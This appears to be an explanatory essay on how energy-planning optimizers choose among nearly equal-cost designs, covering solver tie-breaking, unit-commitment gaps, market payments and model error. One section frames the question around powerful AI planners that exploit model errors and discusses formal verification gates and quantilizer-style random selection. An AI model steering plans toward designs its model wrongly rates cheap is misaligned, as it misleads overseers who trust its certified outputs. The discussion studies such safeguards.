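# How an exact optimizer chooses among nearly equal plans, and whether random selection is safer

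## Planning models, nearly equal designs and the question of how to choose

Energy system optimization models are computer models that calculate what a region should build to supply its electricity, and sometimes its heat and fuel. The user enters expected demand, weather data, the price of each technology and any limits, such as those on land or carbon emissions. An algorithm then searches for the mix of wind turbines, solar panels, storage and power lines that meets demand at the lowest total cost. According to *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025), such models have been used in energy decisions since the 1970s.

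A planning model usually outputs a single design for each set of inputs, though many other designs typically cost almost the same. If the best design is only half a percent cheaper than the next, and the future price of a wind turbine is uncertain by far more than that, the ranking of the leading designs may reflect errors in the model more than real differences between them. One possible remedy is to pick at random among the good designs instead of always choosing the first-ranked one. This idea is most appealing when the planner is a powerful AI system, which can search a model hard enough to find the model's mistakes.

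### A small power system

PyPSA, an open-source toolbox for modeling power systems, includes a worked example, *Modelling to Generate Alternatives*, that is small enough to serve as a running illustration. It models a single location that consumes about 66 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The planner can build wind, solar, batteries and a hydrogen chain, in which electrolysers turn spare electricity into hydrogen, a store holds the gas, and a turbine turns it back into electricity when wind and sun fall short. As a last resort, the system can leave some demand unserved, at a penalty of 2,000 per megawatt-hour. The problem has 29,206 variables. Six are capacities to build, and the rest describe how the equipment runs at each time step of the year.

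The cheapest design costs 8.08 billion a year. The example's second problem uses the same data and constraints, but the objective is now to build as little wind as possible, and one added constraint caps the total at 5% above the cost of the cheapest design.

| | Cheapest design | Least wind within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost (billion a year) | 8.08 | 8.48 |
| Wind (GW) | 32.5 | 21.3 |
| Solar (GW) | 26.1 | 41.5 |
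| Batteries (GW) | 14.9 | 22.1 |
| Hydrogen storage (GWh) | 3,787 | 6,092 |

A third of the wind capacity has gone and solar has grown by more than half, for a twentieth more money.

A single location needs no power lines. With several locations, the capacity of every line becomes one more thing to choose, and the flows must obey Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how current divides in a network. In 2021 Neumann and Brown, in *The near-optimal feasible space of a renewable power system model*, wrote the yearly cost of such a system as a sum of four parts:

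$$M = \sum c_G G + \sum c_H H + \sum c_F F + \sum w_t \, o \, g_t$$

Here $G$, $H$ and $F$ are the capacities of generators, storage and lines, and each $c$ is the yearly capital cost of one unit. The last term is the cost of running the generators, which is the output $g_t$ in time step $t$ multiplied by its running cost $o$ and by the number of hours $w_t$ that the step represents.

### Modeled cost, true cost and near-ties

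Write $x$ for a design, meaning a list of capacities, and $X$ for the set of feasible designs, those that satisfy every constraint in the model. The **modeled cost** $M(x)$ is the cost the model assigns to $x$ when the equipment runs as cheaply as possible. The **true cost** $T(x)$ is what the design would cost in the world, including effects the model leaves out. The **model error** is the difference between them:

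$$e(x) = M(x) - T(x)$$

A negative error means that the design looks cheaper than it is. An **exact optimizer** returns a design $x^*$ with the lowest modeled cost, $M^*$, up to a small numerical tolerance. (When several designs fall inside the tolerance, details of the solver's algorithm settle which one comes out.)

Nobody can observe $T(x)$ without building $x$. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, distinguish parametric uncertainty, where a model's inputs, such as demand or fuel prices, may be wrong, from structural uncertainty, where its equations may simplify the system or omit part of it. Public opposition to onshore turbines and new transmission lines is a typical omission, since it can delay or stop a project but is hard to price.

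Turan and colleagues write that we can be confident the modeled optimum is not the real one. Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, trace this view to a 1982 paper by E. D. Brill. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the true optimum is only one of a vast number of possible designs, and missing it does little harm if the chosen design is almost as good.

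The **slack** $\varepsilon$ is the percentage above $M^*$ that a planner still accepts. The **near-optimal set** contains every feasible design within it:

$$X_\varepsilon = \{x \in X : M(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, M^*\}$$

The toolbox's user guide, PyPSA's *Modelling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, gives 2% to 20% as the typical range for the slack in the literature and 5% as a common starting value. In the small example, a slack of 1% is about 81 million a year. Because the example is a linear program (all its costs and constraints are linear), any blend of two near-optimal designs is also near-optimal. A system halfway between the two in the table would have 26.9 GW of wind and cost at most 2.5% more than the minimum.

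A **near-tie** is something else. Slack is a number the user picks, whereas a near-tie depends on how wrong the model may be about two particular designs. For designs $x$ and $y$, the definitions give

$$M(x) - M(y) = [T(x) - T(y)] + [e(x) - e(y)]$$

Designs $x$ and $y$ are nearly tied when their modeled costs differ by less than the likely size of the last bracket. Errors that affect both designs equally cancel out in that bracket. For example, if $x$ and $y$ contain the same batteries and use them the same way, no error in the battery price can change their order.

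Wind costs 3.30 billion a year in one design in the table and 2.17 billion in the other. If the other prices were right, wind would have to cost about 36% more than in the model to change which design is cheaper. That is a large error, though not an absurd one for equipment bought twenty years from now. Both designs lie within a 5% slack, but few people would call them tied if only the wind price were uncertain. Errors in the prices of solar and storage could strengthen or weaken that judgment.

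### How flat the cost landscape is

Neumann and Brown searched for different designs of nearly equal cost in a model of the European power system with 100 locations and a full year in two-hour steps. They solved for the cheapest design, then capped total cost and minimized and maximized the capacity of one group of technologies at a time. Modelers call this modeling to generate alternatives. The cheapest fully renewable system cost 246 billion euros a year. A cap only 0.5% above that minimum allowed onshore wind capacity to rise or fall by around 200 GW, and offshore wind by around 150 GW. At 1%, the system could do without a third of its solar capacity. At 4% it could do without onshore wind, at 7.5% without offshore wind, and at 10% without solar.

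Every fully renewable design within 10% of the minimum cost had some hydrogen storage, some grid reinforcement and more than 500 GW of wind, two thirds of the optimal amount. The system could do without either onshore or offshore wind, but not both, and it could do without batteries. A design at the extreme of the range for one technology has less room to vary the others. Neumann and Brown also held prices fixed and modeled only electricity, and they expect that adding heat and transport could change the results considerably. Pedersen and colleagues used a different search method on a model of the European electricity system and also found the near-optimal region "relatively flat".

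With Neumann and Brown's cost assumptions, 200 GW of onshore wind costs about 24 billion euros a year to finance and maintain, and half a percent of the total system cost is 1.2 billion. An error of roughly 5% in the cost of onshore wind, with its substitutes priced correctly, would outweigh that half a percent. Designs that differ by 200 GW of onshore wind and half a percent in cost are therefore near-ties by almost any standard, unlike the pair in the table.

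Studies of other infrastructure have also found many alternatives. *Technology configurations for decarbonizing residential heat supply through district heating* (2026) produced 515 near-optimal designs for heat networks. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) found structurally distinct designs within 10% of the lowest cost for each of eight ways of importing fuels made with electricity.

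The number of designs means little by itself, because a model with continuous variables normally admits infinitely many designs at any slack above zero, most of them trivial variations on one another. The differences between designs matter more, and published searches may understate them. Turan and colleagues compared common search methods on a model of the Swiss energy system and found that the heuristic ones missed large areas of the near-optimal set.

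### Where an AI planner comes in

An AI planner can propose designs in place of the optimization algorithm, while a model still scores them. A family of proposals known as guaranteed safe AI adds a formal check with three components. The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. The **safety specification** defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The **verifier** checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

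*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) works out one version for a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. AI systems help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. Other AI systems then search for a solution together with a proof certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check, so nobody has to trust the system that did the searching. The specifications can be probabilistic. One of Dalrymple's examples requires that the chance of a harm that inaction would have avoided stay below one in 10,000. Dalrymple lists long-term planning of transmission capacity as a possible application.

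The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on deploying powerful AI behind such gates has become less likely, and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. Transmission planning is still included, and Ammann describes a planning tool whose recommendations come with "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model".

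That qualification limits what the check can do for a planner. *SafeInferCom* (2026) states this limit for its method of checking a robot's plan while an AI system is still generating it. The verifier classifies each plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. Its guarantee holds relative to the user's task specification and does not cover anything missing from the model.

For a power system, the specification might require that supply cover demand in all but a few hours of the year, that emissions stay under a cap and that modeled cost lie within 1% of the minimum. A verifier can check all of this, including the claim about the minimum, because in a linear program a second set of numbers, the dual solution, proves a lower bound on cost. But every such proof assumes the prices in the model, so it remains valid even if a turbine price is wrong. The verifier can therefore certify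 that $x$ has a lower modeled cost than $y$, but not that $x$ is actually cheaper. Every design in the near-optimal set that meets the other requirements passes, so the planner has to choose among them.

An exact optimizer chooses the design with the lowest modeled cost, which is the true cost plus an error: $M(x) = T(x) + e(x)$. A design can rank first because it is cheap or because its error is large and negative, and the optimizer cannot distinguish the two cases. **Exploitation of model error** is search that moves toward designs because the model underestimates their cost. It requires no intent, since an ordinary linear programming solver does it whenever a mistake in the data makes an option look too cheap.

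### What a random choice costs and what it buys

Suppose that the planner draws a design $R$ at random from the near-optimal set instead of returning $x^*$. (A better-known relative of this rule, the quantilizer, draws from the best fraction of a probability distribution that people already trust.) Averaged over the draws, the change in true cost is

$$E[T(R)] - T(x^*) = \big(E[M(R)] - M^*\big) - \big(E[e(R)] - e(x^*)\big)$$

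The first bracket on the right is the premium in modeled cost, which the model gives directly. It is never negative and cannot exceed the slack, which is 81 million a year in the small example at 1%. The second bracket is how much less the random draw gains from model error than the exact optimum does. The model cannot give this figure, because it consists entirely of errors that nobody has measured.

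Random selection lowers the expected true cost only when the loss it avoids by exploiting model error less (the second bracket) is larger than the real value it gives up by not taking the modeled minimum (the first bracket). A planner who worries mainly about rare and very large errors might accept a loss on average in return for protection against them, but would still need to know the size of both brackets.

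## How solvers pick one design from many with almost the same cost

A planner who runs an ordinary solver is already using a rule to choose among nearly equal designs, usually without knowing what it is. In a linear program, the rule depends on the problem's geometry and the algorithm. If the problem includes on-or-off decisions, it also depends on when the solver stops searching.

### Corners, ties and near-ties

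Each constraint in a linear program cuts the space of designs with a flat boundary, so the feasible set is a solid with flat faces and corners, called **vertices**. Designs of equal cost lie on parallel flat sheets. As a sheet moves toward lower cost, the last part of the solid it touches is the optimum. This is usually a single vertex, but if the sheet is parallel to an edge or face there, it touches the whole edge or face, and all the designs on it are exactly tied for the lowest cost.

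Corner designs contain many zeros. Solvers put a linear program into a standard form,

$$\min \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax = b, \quad x \ge 0$$

with $n$ variables and $m$ independent equations, where $n$ is larger than $m$. Setting $n-m$ suitable variables to zero leaves $m$ equations in $m$ unknowns, and these determine the rest. Every corner arises in this way, so at least $n-m$ of its variables are zero. In a planning model, a zero may be a technology that the design does not build at some location, or a line that carries nothing in some hour.

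Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, show with two variables how much can depend on a tie. The task is to make $x_1$ as large as possible, subject to

$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 101, \qquad x_1 \le 100, \qquad x_2 \le 100$$

(The paper prints the first inequality the other way round, but the solutions it lists require this direction.) The feasible set is a right-angled triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). The best value of $x_1$ is 100, and every point on the right-hand edge, from (100, 1) to (100, 100), achieves it. Suppose someone also wants $x_2$, which the objective leaves out, to be large. The optimal edge contains both the best and the worst values of $x_2$, and nothing in the objective favors either one.

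A slight change to one constraint removes the tie. Viens and colleagues replace $x_1 \le 100$ with $99x_1 + x_2 \le 9901$, which moves the upper right corner from (100, 100) to (99, 100) and leaves the other two where they were. The right-hand edge now tilts slightly left, so (100, 1) is the only optimum and an exact optimizer must return it. Yet (99, 100) is only 1% worse on the objective and has a hundred times as much $x_2$. Viens and colleagues note that a different data source or cost estimate could easily produce a shift of this size.

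The two triangles also show how a tie differs from a near-tie when the objective is slightly wrong. Suppose that each unit of $x_2$ is really worth $\delta$ units of $x_1$. In the right-angled triangle, any positive $\delta$, however small, makes (100, 100) the only true optimum, and any negative $\delta$ makes it (100, 1). In the leaning triangle, (99, 100) becomes better than (100, 1) only when $99 + 100\delta > 100 + \delta$, or $\delta > 1/99$. That is an error of about 1% of the value of a unit of $x_1$, which is still small compared with the usual errors in cost data.

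Real networks contain such ties too. Viens and colleagues solve a network of three locations with the standard linear approximation of power flow, which ignores losses in the lines. The commercial solver Gurobi assigns all 100 units of output to the first generator at a cost of 5,000, though assigning them all to the second would cost the same. Under the full equations for alternating current, the solver's plan is infeasible, and the operator would have to switch the second generator on. Ties multiply as a network grows, because each way of resolving a tie in one part of the grid can combine with each way of resolving one elsewhere.

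### Which point the algorithm returns

The **simplex method** starts at a corner and moves along edges to neighboring corners until no neighbor is better, so it always ends at a corner. In the right-angled triangle, a run that starts at (1, 100) can follow the top edge to (100, 100) or the sloping edge to (100, 1). Both are optimal, so the rule for choosing edges determines whether $x_2$ ends at its maximum or its minimum. In the leaning triangle, both routes end at (100, 1). One of them passes through (99, 100), and its last step lowers $x_2$ by 99 units to raise $x_1$ by one.

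**Interior-point methods**, also called barrier methods, move through the interior of the solid and approach its boundary only as they near the optimum. *A New Crossover Algorithm for LP Inspired by the Spiral Dynamic* (Liu and Lu, 2024) states that when a whole face is optimal, these methods converge to its analytic center, the point that maximizes the product of the remaining distances to the constraints. On the optimal edge of the right-angled triangle, that product is $(x_2 - 1)(100 - x_2)$, so they converge to the midpoint, (100, 50.5).

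The center depends on how the modeler wrote the problem. Adding the constraint $x_2 \ge 0$ changes no costs and excludes no designs, because $x_2$ is already at least 1 everywhere in the triangle. But the product gains a factor of $x_2$, which moves the center to about (100, 66.8). This shift is a **model artifact**, a feature of the output that comes from how somebody built or solved the model rather than from the system it describes. Solvers normally delete a redundant constraint this obvious before they start, but subtler ones can remain.

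First-order methods, a newer family, take many steps that each need little computation, and they run well on graphics processors. According to Liu and Lu, these methods can reach any point of the optimal face, depending on where they start.

Most modern solvers follow an interior-point run with **crossover**, which moves from the interior solution to an optimal corner. Corner solutions are more precise and make better starting points when the user changes the model slightly and solves it again. Some crossover methods break ties by adding small random amounts to the costs, so chance determines which of the tied corners the solver returns. One group has proved that this doesn't worsen the objective value if the amounts are small enough.

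### Two answers to the same energy model

Crossover can take longer than the rest of the solution process, so modelers are tempted to switch it off. In *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, Bröchin, Pickering and colleagues (2022) used Calliope, an open-source framework for energy models, to solve 14 variants of models of Europe, the United Kingdom and the city of Bangalore with and without crossover. Each variant covered about half a year in hourly steps. Without crossover, the interior-point method failed on one variant. In 12 of the other 13, the costs of the two solutions differed by at most five parts in ten million, and in the last by two parts in a million.

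| Model variant | Extra cost of interior solution | Nonzero variables, corner | Nonzero variables, interior | Solution time, corner / interior (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, first | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 27% | 62% | 4,008 / 1,869 |
| Europe, fourth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 43% | 56% | 56 / 54 |
| United Kingdom, sixth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 41% | 5,347 / 3,888 |
| Bangalore, first | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 33% | 84% | 3,818 / 1,360 |

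For Bangalore, the extra cost is about six units of money on a total of 278 million, yet the two solutions describe different systems. The model can install capacity in 166 combinations of technology and location. The corner solution uses about 88 of them (53%), and the interior solution uses about 154 (93%). Some of the additional capacities may be too small to matter, since Bröchin and colleagues counted every value above 10⁻¹⁰ as nonzero.

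The location of production also changed, enough to show in the totals. In the interior solution, one location generates much more of the electricity and sends it over power lines to the others, which generate less for themselves. Many patterns of flow have almost the same total cost because line capacity costs very little in this model and using a line costs nothing. An interior-point method tends to keep every variable that costs nothing away from zero, so it uses all the lines, whereas crossover pushes as many variables as possible to zero and so uses few.

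Bröchin and colleagues consider the corner solution more realistic and easier to interpret. That is plausible for power lines, which are not free in reality. But the model contains no information about their cost, and the corner solution leaves them out because of how the algorithm works. If a real system spread its equipment widely, the same tendency to set variables to zero would be misleading.

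The obvious fix is to give free equipment a small invented price, or dummy cost. The Bangalore model already had dummy carbon costs, included only to stop the solver from allocating unused capacity. In the variant that failed, those costs were 26 times smaller than in the variant that succeeded, and the interior-point method had to search a large, almost flat region with no natural boundary. Multiplying the cost of transmission capacity by 100 fixed the problem, as did capping the capacity. However, the dummy cost then affects how much transmission the design contains. Bröchin and colleagues warn that it is hard to find a dummy cost that is high enough for the solver and still realistic.

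### Breaking ties with noise

PyPSA-Eur, an open model of the European energy system built with the PyPSA toolbox, has another way to deal with ties, which is to add small random amounts to costs. Its *Configuration* guide describes a setting, `noisy_costs`, that adds between 0.009 and 0.011 euros per megawatt-hour to the running cost of each generator and between 0.09 and 0.11 to the capital cost of each line. Another setting fixes the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the noise. Users can override both settings in a file of their own.

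The noise averages about 0.01 euros per megawatt-hour, so it gives a small positive cost to generators that would otherwise run for free, much as a dummy cost does. It also varies from one generator to the next, which separates generators that would otherwise tie. The noise can differ between two generators by at most 0.002 euros per megawatt-hour, or 2,000 euros for every terawatt-hour they produce, so any larger real difference in modeled cost will normally override it.

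With the same seed, data and solver settings, a second run should return the same design, so colleagues can reproduce a result. The choice is still arbitrary, since a different seed could lead to another of the tied designs. Choosing this way also doesn't protect against model error. The solver optimizes exactly for the noisy prices, as if they were correct, and the noise stays fixed throughout the run, unlike noise that a planner redraws at each evaluation.

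### Integer programs and the optimality gap

Every day, grid operators decide which power plants to run in each hour of the next day, a problem called **unit commitment**. A coal plant is either on or off, and when it is on it must produce at least some minimum output. Starting a plant costs money, and once started it may have to stay on for several hours. The on-or-off decisions make the problem an integer program, in which some variables can only be zero or one. Eldridge (2020) gives the size of a test case based on PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Without transmission lines or reserves, a single day has 293,233 constraints and 121,321 variables, of which 24,264 are on-or-off decisions.

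Solvers handle such problems with **branch and bound**. They first let the on-or-off variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. The cost of its solution is a lower bound, since restoring the on-or-off restriction cannot reduce the cost. The solver then splits the problem into branches, such as one with a certain plant on and one with it off, and repeats the process on each. Along the way it finds schedules that satisfy every restriction, and it discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the cost of the best schedule so far.

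Write $z$ for the cost of the best schedule so far, $z^*$ for the unknown minimum and $z_{LB}$ for the lower bound. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, distinguish the optimality gap from the gap that the solver can actually calculate:

$$z - z^* \;\le\; z - z_{LB}$$

The solver stops when $z \le (1+\alpha)\,z_{LB}$ for some tolerance $\alpha$, or when time runs out. Like the slack $\varepsilon$, the tolerance defines a set of acceptable schedules, from which the solver takes the first one it reaches.

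*Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), by researchers at US national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, gives 0.1% and 0.001% as gaps that operators use in practice. It describes the choice among schedules within the gap as random. The word fits only loosely, because the choice depends on factors such as the solver's settings and the time limit, not on a draw from a known probability distribution. Deliberate random selection would at least make the odds of each schedule explicit.

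Running the solver until the gap is zero does not always leave a single best design, because integer programs can also have exact ties. For example, two identical generators can swap schedules without changing the total cost. According to a tutorial from NREL, a US national energy laboratory, even the best commercial solvers cannot fully avoid these duplicates, but identical units often share a site and an owner, in which case the swap matters little.

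### Equal totals, unequal payments

When units have different owners, the operator's choice of schedule affects how much each owner earns. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, simulated 17 generators with demand data from Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. They found that schedules of nearly the same total cost could pay individual generators very different amounts. Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, reached the same conclusion with a version of the utility's scheduling program. The effect was worst for marginal plants, which often set the price.

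Those experiments used Lagrangian relaxation, an older method that drops the constraints linking the generators, charges a penalty for violating them and then repairs the result. Branch and bound finds cheaper schedules. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren tested whether this solves the problem, using a day of actual offers from all 276 dispatchable generators in New England's market. The cheapest schedule in their simplified model cost $8.07 million. Eleven runs of the older method, with slightly different settings, produced schedules that cost 0.53% to 1.82% more. In each run, 109 to 141 generators earned a different amount than in the optimal schedule.

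Prices cause part of the difference. The operator pays every generator the same hourly price, which normally reflects the cost of the most expensive flexible plant then running. A different schedule can change which plant sets the price. Branch and bound found five schedules before reaching the optimum. The first cost only $398 more than the minimum, but its price in one hour was $114.95 per megawatt-hour, against $59.72 in the optimal schedule. In another example, two generators that had made identical offers received identical schedules in the optimum but schedules that differed from each other in all five earlier solutions.

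Most American operators soften these effects with **make-whole payments**, which cover any loss a generator makes over the day. These payments almost eliminated the differences among the branch-and-bound schedules in the simplified model, but not in a fuller model that included demand bids, reserves and the transmission network. In the fuller model, the solver passed through 38 schedules before reaching the optimum, and a better schedule did not always bring payments closer to the optimal ones. The 17th schedule fell about $14,000 short of the best total benefit of $10.87 million, and generators' earnings differed from their optimal level by an average of $0.04 per megawatt-hour. The 34th fell only $111 short, but the average difference was $0.26.

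Results from a single day don't show whether gains and losses cancel out over time. In *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, Sioshansi and Tignor simulated New England's system day by day through 2005, with make-whole payments. They ran the year at each of four stopping tolerances: 1%, 0.01% (their solver's default), 0.0001% and zero. The table gives the annual surplus of four generators (revenue minus the costs stated in their offers) in thousands of dollars.

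| Generator | 1% gap | 0.01% gap | 0.0001% gap | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 070 | 24,421 | 25,010 | 25,084 | 25,426 |
| 235 | 5,489 | 4,868 | 4,774 | 4,778 |
| 261 | 485 | 202 | 29 | 26 |
| 285 | 7,327 | 13,884 | 9,177 | 8,077 |

Generator 285's earnings in its best and worst years differ by 81% of what it would earn under optimal schedules. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% moved its earnings further from the optimal amount. These are the extreme cases. Of the 276 generators, 25 never ran and another 80 had identical schedules in all four simulations.

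On one day in September, Generator 070 produced almost the same amount of electricity under the 0.01% tolerance as in the optimum, 11,693 megawatt-hours against 11,805. But the price in one afternoon hour was $60 per megawatt-hour under the tolerance, compared with $502 in the optimum, because the two schedules had different plants running. The generator earned $234,000 less that day, more than half of its loss for the year.

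Sioshansi and Tignor found that earnings varied most for flexible plants, which run for a few hours at peak demand. To meet demand on a hot afternoon, the operator may have to choose between starting such a plant briefly and starting a slower one earlier in the day. If both options cost about the same, the solver's choice may determine a large part of the flexible plant's annual income. Prices were also least stable in Connecticut, where a shortage of transmission limited imports. Prices should guide investment in these plants and places, but they depend partly on which plan the solver chooses.

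The study used generators' offers from one day in February for the entire year, so its dollar figures do not describe what any real plant earned. It also assumed at first that demand does not respond to prices. When Sioshansi and Tignor let customers respond even weakly, the basic finding still held but in a much milder form, with the largest differences in the system-wide price falling from about $130 per megawatt-hour to $26.

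### Pricing rules that limit the damage

All of this work used roughly the same pricing rule. The operator fixed each plant's on-or-off status according to the chosen schedule, then set the price from the marginal cost of the plants that were on. Eldridge and colleagues asked whether the instability comes from the choice of schedule or from that rule.

Their small example has 15 generators of 25 megawatts each and a demand just above 225 megawatts. Five generators cost $10 per megawatt-hour and five cost $25, and all ten can run at any level. The other five cost $15 but can only run at full output or not at all. The cheapest schedule runs all the $10 units and four of the $15 units, and covers the small remainder with a $25 unit. Any of the five $15 units can be the one left out, so there are five optimal schedules.

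Under the usual rule, the $25 unit sets the price. Each all-or-nothing unit that runs makes a profit of $250, and the idle one makes nothing. Swapping a running unit with the idle one moves $250 from one owner to another, a redistribution of $500 counting both the loss and the gain. The total cost of the schedule stays at about $2,750.

The alternative is to calculate the price from a relaxed problem in which plants can be partly on. One of the $15 units could then supply the last bit of demand, so the price is $15. An all-or-nothing unit makes no profit whether it runs or not, so its owner has no reason to prefer one schedule over another. The $25 unit receives a tiny make-whole payment. Eldridge and colleagues calculate that in this example the usual rule, unlike the relaxed one, gives owners a reason to bid strategically, which raises the expected cost of the schedule by 1.4%.

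The general argument rests on **lost opportunity cost**, the difference between what a generator earns and the most it could earn at the same prices if it chose its own schedule. When the prices are the same for every schedule, so is that maximum. A generator's profit under one schedule can therefore differ from its profit under another by no more than its lost opportunity costs under the two schedules combined. Adding these up over all generators, and applying a similar argument to consumers, gives a limit on the total redistribution $\Delta$:

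$$\Delta \;\le\; 2\,(z - z_{LB}) + 4\,(z - z_{rel})$$

The first bracket is the solver's gap. The second is the integrality gap, which is how much the relaxation understates the cost of the schedule. In it, $z_{rel}$ is the minimum cost of the relaxed problem that sets the prices. An operator can calculate both brackets without knowing the optimal schedule. The bound does not apply to the usual rule, whose prices can change with the schedule.

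Eldridge and colleagues also tested the rules on larger systems. They collected 164 schedules from a standard test system with 96 generators and 71 from two days of PJM data with about 1,000 generators, all with gaps of at most 0.1%. Under four pricing rules, they compared each schedule with the best one known. The figures are average redistribution as a share of total cost.

| Pricing rule | 96-generator system | PJM |
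|---|---|---|
| On-or-off status fixed by the schedule | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Only plants in the schedule can be partly on | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| All plants can be partly on, loose constraints | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| All plants can be partly on, tight constraints | 0.12% | 0.01% |

Constraints are tight when the relaxed problem is close to the real one. In the 96-generator system, the average integrality gap was 0.28% with tight constraints and about 30% with loose ones. Four times 30% is more than the entire cost of the schedule, so the bound is uninformative with loose constraints, although the actual redistribution was far smaller. With tight constraints, redistribution never exceeded about a tenth of the bound.

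Eldridge and colleagues do not claim that the tight rule is the best way to run a market. Operators also have to consider how prices affect investment and how far consumers should compensate generators for lost opportunities. The comparison is still informative about near-ties because the schedules were the same under all four rules. The tight rule made the arbitrary choice of schedule nearly harmless by reducing its effect on payments, without changing how the schedule was chosen. A lottery among the same schedules would have given owners of identical plants equal chances, but under the usual pricing rule each draw would still have shifted payments.

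## Where the deciding cost differences come from

When the modeled costs of two designs differ by more than the solver's tolerance, the solver chooses the one with the lower cost, even if the difference is only a hundredth of a percent. That difference may be real, or it may come from a wrong price or a simplification that favors one design.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose that wrong prices are the only errors in a model. Write $\delta_k$ for the model's price of technology $k$ minus its true price, and $x_k$ and $y_k$ for the capacities of that technology in two designs. Then

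$$e(x) - e(y) = \sum_k \delta_k \,(x_k - y_k)$$

An error in a technology's price affects the comparison between two designs only in proportion to the difference in how much of that technology they include. In an invented example, designs A and B each have 100 GW of onshore wind at 90 euros per kilowatt a year. Design A adds 20 GW of batteries at 80 euros, and design B adds 9 GW of hydrogen storage at 180 euros.

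| Cost (billion euros a year) | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prices | 10.600 | 10.620 | +0.020 |
| Wind 20% dearer | 12.400 | 12.420 | +0.020 |
| Batteries 2% dearer | 10.632 | 10.620 | −0.012 |

The error in the wind price adds 1.8 billion to each total, 90 times the gap between the designs, and decides nothing. The error in the battery price is worth only 32 million, but it reverses the ranking. (The wind price would still matter in a comparison with a third design that had less wind.)

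More generally, if the errors of two designs have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. If $\sigma$ is 5% of total cost, this standard deviation is 2.2% when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.7% when it is 0.99. A model can therefore rank two similar designs correctly even if its totals for both are badly wrong.

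### Uncertain technology costs

In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) measured how much uncertain prices can change the cheapest design for a fully renewable European electricity system. They used optimistic and pessimistic price projections from the Danish Energy Agency, mostly for 2050.

| Technology | Yearly cost per kilowatt (euros) |
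|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 73–109 |
| Offshore wind | 178–245 |
| Solar | 36–53 |
| Batteries | 30–125 |
| Hydrogen storage | 111–259 |

The study drew 500 sets of prices, treating every value in a range as equally likely and each price as independent of the others, and fitted a polynomial to predict the results for prices in between. The minimum cost ranged from 160 to 220 billion euros a year. Every least-cost design had between 600 and 1,100 GW of wind, at least 350 GW of solar and some hydrogen storage, but some designs had no batteries. Onshore wind and battery capacity varied most. New transmission varied least, and the grid grew to about twice its present size in all cases.

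An error in one technology's price can also change how much the model builds of another. Grid expansion depended strongly on the price of hydrogen storage, because the grid and the storage both help even out swings in wind power that last for days or weeks. Solar capacity depended on the prices of onshore wind and batteries as well as solar's own price.

Neumann and Brown acknowledge that drawing each technology's price independently ignores links between technologies, such as onshore and offshore turbines. If the same error affected both prices, it would partly cancel in a comparison between a design with more onshore wind and one with more offshore wind. Independent draws could then make that comparison look less certain than it is.

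A linear model can respond abruptly to prices. PyPSA's *Stochastic optimisation example* serves a constant demand of one megawatt from solar, wind, gas and lignite. When gas costs 40 euros per megawatt-hour, the cheapest design is only a gas plant. At 70 euros, the model adds 1.48 MW of solar and 1.38 MW of wind and keeps almost all the gas capacity. At 100 euros, 0.99 MW of lignite replaces the gas plant completely.

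The gas plant is 60% efficient and lignite power costs 150 euros per megawatt-hour to produce, so their running costs are equal when gas costs 90 euros per megawatt-hour. In the code the two plants also cost the same to build, so the optimizer chooses only gas when gas costs 89 euros and only lignite when it costs 91. Modelers call this penny switching. The equal building costs look like a mistake, because the example's cost table gives lignite about 131,000 euros per megawatt a year and gas 61,000, but the code uses the gas figure for both. With the table's figure, a lignite plant would have to run about 4,200 hours a year to beat gas at 100 euros, so gas would still be cheaper for plants that run fewer hours.

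### Coarse regions and time steps

To keep a model solvable, modelers merge neighboring locations into regions and combine hours into longer steps. Both tend to lower the modeled cost because they average out local bottlenecks and hours of scarcity. In *Exploring carbon dioxide removal strategies to help decarbonise Europe using high-resolution modelling* (2026), going from 90 locations to 39 cut total cost by 5%, and treating the whole year as a single time step cut it by more than 30%. The 5% reduction came mainly from lower investment in solar and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so merging locations can change the cost difference between two designs.

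Frysztacki, Hagenmeyer and Brown (2022), in *Inverse methods*, tested whether plans from coarse models work on a more detailed grid. They optimized a fully renewable European system with between 37 and 217 regions, spread the resulting capacities over 1,250 locations, and simulated a year of operation without adding capacity. With one region per country, the system failed to meet 8.2% of demand, even with the best of three methods for spreading the capacities. With 217 regions, it still failed to meet 3% to 3.5%.

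The coarse models had placed wind turbines on windy coasts and solar panels in the sunny south, and the power could not reach consumers in places such as southern Germany and Poland. To confirm the cause, Frysztacki and colleagues gave all lines inside each original region unlimited capacity, and with the best spreading method the shortages disappeared. The coarse model's error therefore favors designs that generate power far from consumers. A design with turbines closer to cities looks more expensive because its sites are less windy, though it may need less of the transmission that the coarse model leaves out.

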